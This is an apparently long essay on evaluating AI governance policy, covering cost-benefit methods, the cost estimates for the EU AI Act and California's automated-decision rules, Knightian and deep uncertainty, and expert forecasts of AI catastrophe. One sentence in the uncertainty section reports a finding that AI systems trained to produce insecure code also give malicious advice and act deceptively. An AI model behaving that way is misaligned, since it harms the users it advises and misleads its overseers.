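# Evaluating AI governance policy under deep uncertainty, multi-level causation and lock-in

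## How policies are normally evaluated, and what the method assumes

Policy evaluation is the study of what a law, standard or public programme will do, or has done, and whether the result justifies the cost. Governments have evaluated policies on dams, medicines, car safety and air pollution for decades. They have recently begun to do the same for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company commitments and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence.

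AI governance already takes several forms. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, treats AI much as older law treats machinery. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Other laws target one kind of output, such as deceptive AI-generated campaign material, which more than half of US states ban or require to carry a disclaimer. California and Illinois regulate businesses that use software in hiring. AI developers have also published commitments to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

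Analysts can evaluate such a rule before adoption (ex ante) by forecasting its effects, or afterwards (ex post) by measuring them. Both depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. Suppose complaints about biased hiring software fall by a tenth in the year after a new law. The law did not necessarily cause the whole drop, because vendors might have improved their products anyway. Before adoption, the analyst has to project what would happen both with the rule and without it. After adoption, the analyst can observe what happened with the rule, but has to reconstruct what would have happened without it from earlier trends or from places that have no such law.

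The counterfactual matters for costs as well. If a company would have tested its product anyway, the test is not a cost of the law that requires it. Much of the dispute over the cost of the AI Act was about how much of the required work companies would have done without it.

### The steps of a cost-benefit analysis

The standard tool for evaluating a policy before it is adopted is cost-benefit analysis, which compares options by the sum of their probability-weighted benefits minus costs, usually measured in money. The analyst lists the options, always including doing nothing new, then lists the outcomes each option could lead to and gives each outcome a probability and then a value. Outcomes without market prices have to be valued in other ways. For example, US agencies value a small reduction in the risk of death largely from studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

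Costs and benefits also arrive at different times, so the analyst discounts later ones by a fixed percentage a year. The choice of percentage can outweigh everything else. A loss of $1 billion fifty years from now counts as about $370 million today at a rate of 2%, and as about $34 million at 7%. In symbols, an option's net present value is the sum, over all years t and outcomes i, of

p(i,t) × [B(i,t) − C(i,t)] ÷ (1 + r)^t

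where p is the probability of the outcome, B and C are its benefit and cost, and r is the discount rate. Last comes sensitivity analysis: the analyst changes the doubtful inputs one at a time, or several together, and checks whether the ranking of the options survives.

A hypothetical rule requires AI developers to test their models before release. It costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would cost $50 billion. If testing cuts the yearly probability of the accident by 0.6 percentage points, the expected benefit is 0.006 × $50 billion, or $300 million a year, for a net gain of $100 million. If testing cuts the probability by only 0.2 points, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, for a net loss of $100 million. The rule breaks even at a reduction of 0.4 points.

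The conclusion therefore depends on a difference of 0.4 percentage points in annual risk, which would take a long time to detect from experience. Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year without the rule. The chance of ten years passing without an accident is then about 90% without the rule, 92% if testing achieves the smaller cut, and 96% if it achieves the larger one. A decade without an accident is likely in all three cases, so a government would learn almost nothing from it about whether the rule was worth the $2 billion in costs it imposed.

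### The price of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the proposal for the AI Act and compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. Commission staff estimated costs with a standard model, in which they listed the tasks each requirement creates, estimated the hours, and multiplied by an hourly wage. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

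| Requirement | Maximum cost per system | Place in the Commission's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Counted |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, since firms must make their product work anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, since it falls on the user and not the supplier |

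The three counted items come to a little over €10,000. The Commission then subtracted about a third for work companies would do without the law, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or "roughly 4-5%" of development cost. (The division gives 3.5% to 4.1%.) An outside conformity check, where the law requires one, would add €3,000 to €7,500. To reach a total, staff applied the 4–5% to a high forecast of EU spending on AI in 2025, €65 billion, and got about €3 billion. They then assumed only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk, which reduced the compliance cost to between €100 million and €500 million, with about €100 million more for verification.

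*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, drew partly on the Commission's own material. According to Tech Monitor, it forecast compliance costs of over €10 billion a year by 2025, at least twenty times the Commission's figure, and a 20% drop in European AI investment.

Most of the gap comes from assumptions about which costs to count and how many AI systems the law would cover. All five items in the table add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000, and 17% is the figure in the headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Seventeen per cent of €65 billion is about €11 billion. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that led the Commission's supporting study, replied that the critics had apparently applied its upper bound to all AI systems, when the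 study assumed that 10% would face the main costs.

On that point CEPS was right, since the Act's main requirements do not apply to all AI. The critics had a better case on other items. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that his figure included a quality-management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one. This is a disagreement about the counterfactual, which a survey of companies could have partly settled. The high-risk share was even less certain. The Commission conceded that it could not estimate costs precisely, because legislators had not yet decided the list of high-risk uses. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed the 10% figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI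 Act* and asked for a substitute assessment. The Commission's total also leaves out human oversight, which its staff put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for a user who needs it, so two years of oversight for a single user would cost more than the supplier's whole compliance bill.

The Commission quantified few of the Act's benefits. It cited an analysis estimating that a common EU framework on AI ethics would add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, but it gave no probability for any harm the Act might prevent and no monetary value for an avoided death, injury or act of discrimination. It described these effects in words and ranked the options by how far each would achieve them. In one passage, the staff considered recruitment software that would be profitable only if its maker did not have to stop it discriminating against women. They wrote that the choice implicit in the law is that the right to non-discrimination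 "prevails over the loss of economic activity". This is a defensible value judgement, but it was not derived from a cost-benefit calculation.

### California's automated-decision rules

A more recent American case went further by putting a dollar figure on both costs and benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules for businesses that use automated tools to make significant decisions about people, as part of a package that also requires cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. The agency completed the package in September 2025, and the first obligations took effect on 1 January 2026 (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*).

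In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, the California Privacy Protection Agency's economists, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), estimated that complying with the automated-decision rules would take a software developer four to six hours a day for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 per business. Because they did not know how many businesses the rules would cover, they calculated the total cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 firms under the state's privacy law and averaged the results. This gave $835 million for the first year, out of $3.5 billion for the whole package. A month earlier, the agency (2024) had published a preliminary estimate of $1.43 billion for the automated-decision rules, assuming that all 52,326 firms would have to comply.

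In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules to tools that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. It lowered its estimate of the share of firms covered to 10%, citing its "knowledge and expertise". The ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, of which the automated-decision rules accounted for $448 million. Over about a year, the assumed coverage had gone from all firms to an average of 58% and then to 10%. Some of that fall reflects a real change in the rules and some is guesswork, and no one can tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

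The agency estimated benefits of $282 billion over ten years, to be weighed against these costs. All of that money is avoided cybercrime, which the agency credited solely to the audits and risk assessments. Behnke and colleagues had found no data to estimate any benefit from the automated-decision rules. Those rules therefore show a net loss of $448 million on their own, although the package that includes them shows a net gain of $277 billion. Neither figure measures whether job applicants will be treated more fairly, which was a large part of the reason for having the rules.

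The $282 billion estimate is itself suspect. Behnke and colleagues projected that, without the regulations, California's annual losses from seven kinds of cybercrime would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036, or about 52% a year. They also assumed that victims report only a fifth of such losses, a rate that comes from a single ransomware group. When the California Privacy Protection Agency later delayed the audits, the estimated ten-year benefit rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, most likely because the ten-year window now included later years with much higher projected losses. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official summary form, also lists the "less stringent" alternative at $7.8 billion, more than the regulation itself, apparently because the agency had updated the costs of its own choice but not those of the alternatives.

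Business groups criticized the estimate from the opposite direction. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a review for the California Chamber of Commerce, predicted a substantial net loss in both the near and long term. According to the CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), they alleged that the estimate, among other errors, used pay rates that were too low for auditors and staff, excluded out-of-state firms that sell into California, and left out lasting productivity losses.

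Costs and benefits that are left unpriced seem to support the position of whoever mentions them. The Center for Data Innovation said that its total excluded unquantifiable costs. The California agency wrote on its form that the unquantified benefits were "much more significant" than the unquantified costs. Neither organisation had a number to support its claim.

### US federal guidance

American federal agencies have had a general duty to weigh costs and benefits since Executive Order 12866 of 1993, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews their major rules. Circular A-4, first issued in 2003, contains the instructions for the analysis. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of its revision, calls the circular a durable framework that has served six administrations. The White House updated it in November 2023. The Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget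 (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* summarises the changes: a discount rate of 2%, guidance on who gains and who loses, and an explanation of when agencies may count effects abroad.

The Trump administration rescinded that version in 2025 and restored the 2003 text, with its default discount rates of 3% and 7%. According to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Circular A-94, a sister document on federal spending, still had its very similar 2023 revisions when the paper was written. The return to higher rates lowers the calculated benefits of any rule aimed at harms decades away, as some AI rules are, even though the harms stay the same.

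The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends the 1993 order, and with it the duty to do the analysis, to independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, but objections continue. In November 2026, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reported that two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, want their field exempted because the required analysis offers it little useful guidance. Later that month, Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, accused federal agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing.

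### The argument against relying on the method for AI

Most of these disputes are about inputs, such as a wage, a share of firms or a discount rate. A deeper objection is that the method itself requires conditions that may not hold for AI.

1. Standard analysis needs outcomes that the analyst can list, with usable probabilities.
2. It needs a stable causal model, so that the link from rule to result still holds after the rule takes effect.
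3. It needs errors that governments can correct. An average over good and bad cases is a sensible guide for someone who makes many bets and can back out of the losing ones.
4. It needs facts that analysts can separate from values, so that they can estimate the effects and leave others to judge what the effects are worth.
5. AI governance strains each of these conditions.
6. Therefore a cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule can mislead even when the analyst follows the method correctly.

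The invented testing rule shows how the method's assumptions could fail. Nobody has a record of $50 billion AI accidents from which to derive the 0.6 or the 0.2, and the worst accident may be one that nobody thought to list. Developers may learn to pass the test without making their models safer, or may release first in countries that have no test, and either response changes the number that justified the rule. A large economy can absorb a $50 billion loss but may be unable to undo a change in who controls a critical technology. A testing regime is also hard to withdraw once a whole industry has organised itself around it. Finally, someone had to decide what the $50 billion includes, such as whether it counts deaths abroad.

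The severity of the strain depends on the rule. A duty to tell job applicants that software will assess them has modest costs, which show up in payrolls, and a legislature can repeal it. The strain is greatest for rules on the most capable models, where the feared harms are rare, very large or without precedent. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, take this view. They write that AI proposals are "not easily susceptible" to the standard approach, given great uncertainty on both sides and a potential for "near-existential risk". They would still quantify, but would add other methods and keep regulatory decisions open to revision.

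Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can accept much of this and still argue that a rough, explicit estimate is better than an unstated one. A government that adopts or rejects the testing rule is implicitly judging whether testing cuts the risk by at least 0.4 points, even if no official has written that figure down. Writing the figure down lets others challenge it. CEPS could identify what the critics of the AI Act had done because both sides had published their calculations, and anyone can check California's cybercrime curve for the same reason. Farber's complaint about missing benefits also assumes an account in which they should appear.

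This is a strong argument for showing one's assumptions, but a weaker one for acting on the total. An analyst with decades of accident records can be wrong by half and still produce a useful estimate. Without such records, an analyst might write 0.6 where 0.2 was just as plausible, which can turn a loss into a gain, and an official who reads only the total can't tell.

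## Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty dates from 1921, when the American economist Frank Knight published *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. He used "risk" for odds that people can measure, as a car insurer does from records, and "uncertainty" for odds that they can't. John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* the same year and returned to the subject in a 1937 article. He wrote there that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that the weather is only moderately so. But for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

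In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) applies these ideas to regulation. He divides Knight's uncertainty into bounded and pure forms and distinguishes both from ignorance. The table adds deep uncertainty, a term from the RAND Corporation.

| Situation | What people know | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The outcomes and their probabilities | How often a deployed classifier makes mistakes, measured on thousands of checked cases |
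| Bounded uncertainty | The outcomes, and a range for each probability | The same classifier's error rate among a new group of users, somewhere between 5% and 20% |
| Pure Knightian uncertainty | The outcomes only | Horrific harm from AI within fifty years, which is Sunstein's own example |
| Ignorance | Only some of the outcomes | A side effect of a new training method that nobody has thought of |
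| Deep uncertainty | The parties do not know, or do not agree on, the causal model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes | Whether restricting AI development makes a catastrophe less likely or more likely |

Bounded and pure uncertainty are the ends of a scale. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is nearly a risk, and one between 1% and 99% is nearly pure uncertainty. The width of the range matters because a narrow one can still settle a decision. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of $150 million to $5 billion, so it should go ahead even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall. The same reasoning applies to the invented testing rule for AI models, which breaks even when it cuts the yearly risk of an accident by 0.4 percentage points. The rule passes if engineers agree only that the cut is between 0.5 and 2 points, but if they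 agree only on 0.1 to 2 points, the calculation doesn't settle the decision.

Ignorance is easiest to see in hindsight. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a finding that AI systems which produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Before that discovery, an official listing the dangers of such a system would probably have listed only software vulnerabilities.

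Deep uncertainty overlaps with the other categories. Its best-known definition, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave at RAND in 2003, differs from Knight's idea by covering disagreement as well as lack of knowledge. A government can therefore face deep uncertainty when two ministries are each sure of a probability but their probabilities differ. In climate economics, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) separates deep uncertainty from "shallow" uncertainty, which concerns the value of a parameter inside an accepted model. The number of hours a company needs to document an AI system is a shallow uncertainty. Whether developers respond to a mandatory test by making their AI systems safer or by training them to pass is a deep one, because it concerns which model of the industry is right.

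### The Bayesian objection

Many economists and statisticians deny that Knight's distinction has any use. They are Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, to be revised as evidence comes in. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in 1926 that the bets a person would accept reveal these degrees of belief, and that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents either way.

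The statistician Leonard Savage turned this into a theorem in 1954. He listed rules that consistent preferences should follow and proved that anyone who follows them chooses as if maximising expected value, in whatever units that person cares about, using a single set of probabilities. One rule is the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them.

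In a passage Sunstein quotes, Milton Friedman concluded that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". On this view, a government that adopts or rejects the testing rule reveals a belief about how much testing reduces the risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, published the best-known challenge to Savage in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D, on the color of one ball drawn from the urn.

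| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B, because they know the chance of red, and D over C, because they know that 60 of the 90 balls win under D. No single probability b of black fits both choices. Red has a probability of 1/3, so yellow has a probability of 2/3 − b.

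- Choosing A over B implies 1/3 > b.
- Choosing D over C implies 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b). The right-hand side equals 1 − b, so b > 1/3.

Choosing A and C would be consistent with b below 1/3, and choosing B and D with b above 1/3. A player who thinks b is exactly 1/3 should be indifferent both times. Attitudes to money can't explain the conflict, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The players violate the sure-thing principle, because C and D are A and B with $100 added if the ball is yellow, and that addition should make no difference to which bet they prefer.

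Savage's defenders reply that disliking unknown odds is a mistake, and that governments should not reason this way just because many people do. Rennels and colleagues note that economists still disagree about whether this dislike should count as a standard for good decisions.

### Imprecise probabilities, and Norway in the year 3000

A person who prefers A and D can still be reasoning systematically. The evidence about the urn allows any value of b from 0 to 2/3, so the player might keep the whole range instead of picking one value. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for A, zero for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. Someone who ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning picks A and D without contradiction. This rule is similar to maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Probabilities stated as ranges are called imprecise or interval probabilities. *Applications of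 Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that people who assess AI systems for bias use them to state what they believe given the available knowledge.

The wider a range is, the more likely it is to include the break-even point and leave the decision unresolved. Someone also has to choose the endpoints, and "between 1% and 5%" may be as much a matter of judgement as "3%".

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, raised a different objection to the Bayesian position, using an example that Sunstein repeats. A political scientist could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster asked, "would anyone even contemplate acting on the basis of this numerical magnitude?" Sunstein adds that one could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices, for instance about cars and strangers, but nobody concludes that the dogs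 know the odds.

This shows that a stated probability can be worthless as evidence about the world. It does not refute Savage, who never claimed that probabilities come from the world. Governments also have to decide about AI, and doing nothing is one of the options, whereas no one has to act on Norway's constitution in the year 3000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. It argues that imprecise and contested estimates are normal in managing risk, and that there is nothing better to work with when a choice can't wait.

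Sunstein concedes a good deal to opponents of planning for the worst case under uncertainty. Of the four objections he considers, he ranks the claim that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" above the claim that uncertainty does not exist. He thinks regulators can usually find a range. Whether AI is an exception depends on how wide the ranges are.

### How far experts disagree about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. The others were mostly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events over short periods. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, and those who succeeded received money.

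*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Few people changed their minds.

The tournament also asked participants to predict each other's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may be because people who understand the opposing arguments worry less. Or people with typical views may guess typical answers more easily, in which case the gap would not be evidence about who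 is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, involved 22 people chosen for their disagreement about that risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides then looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. The institute reported that one of the best questions they found would narrow the 20-point gap by about one point. The groups were much closer on whether AI will do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

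A Bayesian can average the two estimates, 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for numbers of such different sizes, is about 1.5%. A safety programme worth funding only if the risk exceeds 5% would be justified under the ordinary average but not the geometric one, and the evidence about AI gives no basis for choosing between them.

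Larger panels have since replaced these one-off exercises. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy institutes every month. Individual experts' doubt about their own answers accounted for 49% of the total spread in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. The type of expert made little difference. Computer scientists as a group predicted much the same as economists.

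In May and June 2026 the panel forecast harms from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results separately for a slow scenario, where AI stays a capable assistant, and a fast one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The median expert put the chance that, by 2100, AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. Participants disagreed about the causes as well as the numbers. Some, but not all, expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything so large could happen.

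Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for less extreme harm. Asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. A government deciding whether to prepare for such an event can use the expert and superforecaster estimates, since most reasonable preparations would be worth making at either probability.

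### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

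Progress has also outpaced the newer panels' forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert on its monthly panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. At the time, people had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems. OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November, and that independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day. Some panel members had given low odds because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so not all of the panel's caution was about AI's ability.

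Other predictions began to look too cautious within weeks. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of expert work, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier predicted that FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, would resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over a quarter of the problems, while earlier models had solved 2%.

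An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. These misses were all in the same direction, which looks more like a shared bias than bad luck. But they also share a cause, the speed of progress in AI reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

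According to Kolt and colleagues, the error that developers measure during training falls smoothly and predictably as they add data and computing power, but specific abilities can appear suddenly. A rule that depends on what models will be able to do in three years therefore depends on something harder to predict than training error.

### Whether extinction probabilities should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. They start from political legitimacy, arguing that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number alone is not a reason. They also argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

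1. Past cases can justify it, as accident records do for car insurance. Human extinction by AI has no comparable cases.
2. A trusted theory can justify it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has such a theory of AI and the institutions around it.
3. The forecaster's record can justify it. But success with ordinary events reveals almost nothing about skill with very rare ones.

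The paper supports the last step with a calculation comparing two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so might report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and then by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, their average scores differ by around 0.0001, while chance moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3. Telling the forecasters apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

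The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk, so we can't yet use that accuracy to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the prediction website Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also show how opinion changes. In the winter of 2021–22, as commentators contradicted each other, the Metaculus estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This is good evidence for forecasting wars a few months ahead, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept such forecasts, as well as forecasts of AI milestones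 (Narayanan co-authored the panel study by Murphy and colleagues). They exclude forecasts of extinction, for which the Ukraine example provides little evidence.

A reader named Aryeh Englander identified a weaker point in the essay in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they can know whether a policy raises or lowers that risk if nobody can estimate it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and by the same logic a government should check that its policies help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people would accept that principle, but it is a political value and isn't evidence about how dangerous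 AI is.

Doubt about the estimates also affects low and high numbers differently. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose a developer's safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters must allow for such errors, and conclude that the result must be a guess. The 1% in this example is a guess, but a reader who knows this should still trust the one-in-a-million estimate less, and should not assume that the danger is zero.

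Even a reliable probability of extinction isn't enough for a cost-benefit analysis, which most needs an estimate of how much a policy would change that probability. Another commenter on the essay made this point, noting that the usual estimates give only the level of risk. If the tests did nothing, the testing rule would be worthless even in a very dangerous world. The 2026 panel partly addressed this by comparing slow and fast progress. But a government can't treat the difference between 2% and 10% as the benefit of slowing AI down, because a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments slowed it.

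### Which AI questions are ordinary risks

Much of AI policy doesn't involve these problems. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort scans, and doctors check a random sample of 2,000 and find 100 mistakes. The error rate is 5%, and standard statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. A regulator can set a limit, compare the software with human staff and estimate what the mistakes cost. The estimated error rate holds as long as the patients resemble those in the sample, the doctors' judgements are right and the vendor doesn't change the software. If the hospital sells the system abroad, the interval no longer applies, but a new sample would provide a new one within weeks.

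Cybercrime losses are harder to forecast, though there is data on past losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is fast, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the fast case. The uncertainty is bounded, so an analyst can check whether a security rule is worth its cost at both ends of the range.

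Catastrophe from the most capable AI models meets every part of RAND's definition of deep uncertainty. Experts disagree about causes, such as whether early disasters would bring protective laws, and their probability estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They also disagree about values, such as whether the harm of extinction includes the loss of all future generations or only the loss of people now alive. Better surveys can describe these disagreements but have not reduced them much.

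A single law can raise questions of risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty. An ordinary survey of companies can estimate how many hours the EU's AI Act adds to the development of recruitment software. The Act also has rules on "systemic risk" from general-purpose models, which it defines as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. An analyst can try to put a range on the foreseeable effects, but a harm that nobody could reasonably foresee falls outside the definition, however large it might be.

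## Rules for choosing without probabilities

A government has to decide what to do about AI even when experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such decisions that use few probabilities or none. Each rule still needs a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a value for every option in every state. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the one step that nearly everyone accepts, which is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They see no single best way to choose among the remaining options.

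### Break-even analysis

An analyst who can't estimate how much a rule will reduce a risk can still calculate how much it would have to reduce it to break even. If the rule costs C a year and the accident would cost L, the rule would have to cut the accident's yearly probability by C ÷ L. For the testing rule, this threshold is $200 million ÷ $50 billion, or 0.4 percentage points.

The same method would help with California's automated-decision rules, which cost $448 million over ten years and have no estimate of benefits. If preventing one unfair rejection of an applicant is worth $10,000 (an invented value), the rules break even by preventing 44,800 of them in a decade, or about 4,500 a year. People who know the state's labour market could usefully debate whether that is likely.

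Break-even analysis becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. If the accident would cost $50 trillion, the testing rule needs to cut its yearly probability by only 0.0004 points. No engineer can tell such a cut from zero, and an equally small chance that testing makes matters worse would cancel it. Sunstein describes a harder case that the method can't settle at all, in which a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more.

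### Three options in three states

Suppose a government can wait, require testing, or impose a moratorium on the most capable AI models. AI may turn out to be benign, harmful or catastrophic. The payoffs are invented and measure net benefit to society.

| Option | Benign | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 20 | −500 |
| Mandatory testing | 90 | 60 | −60 |
| Moratorium | 10 | 10 | 0 |

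Each option is best in one state, so the government can't discard any of them. The next table shows each option's score under four rules. In the formulas, u(a,s) is the payoff of option a in state s, p(s) is the probability of state s and n is the number of states. The expected values use probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Rule | Score of option a | Waiting | Testing | Moratorium | Choice |
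|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Sum over s of p(s) × u(a,s); highest wins | 86.8 | 85.8 | 9.9 | Waiting |
| Insufficient reason | Sum over s of u(a,s) ÷ n; highest wins | −126.7 | 30 | 6.7 | Testing |
| Maximin | Lowest u(a,s) over all s; highest wins | −500 | −60 | 0 | Moratorium |
| Minimax regret | Highest, over all s, of [best payoff in s − u(a,s)]; lowest wins | 500 | 60 | 90 | Testing |

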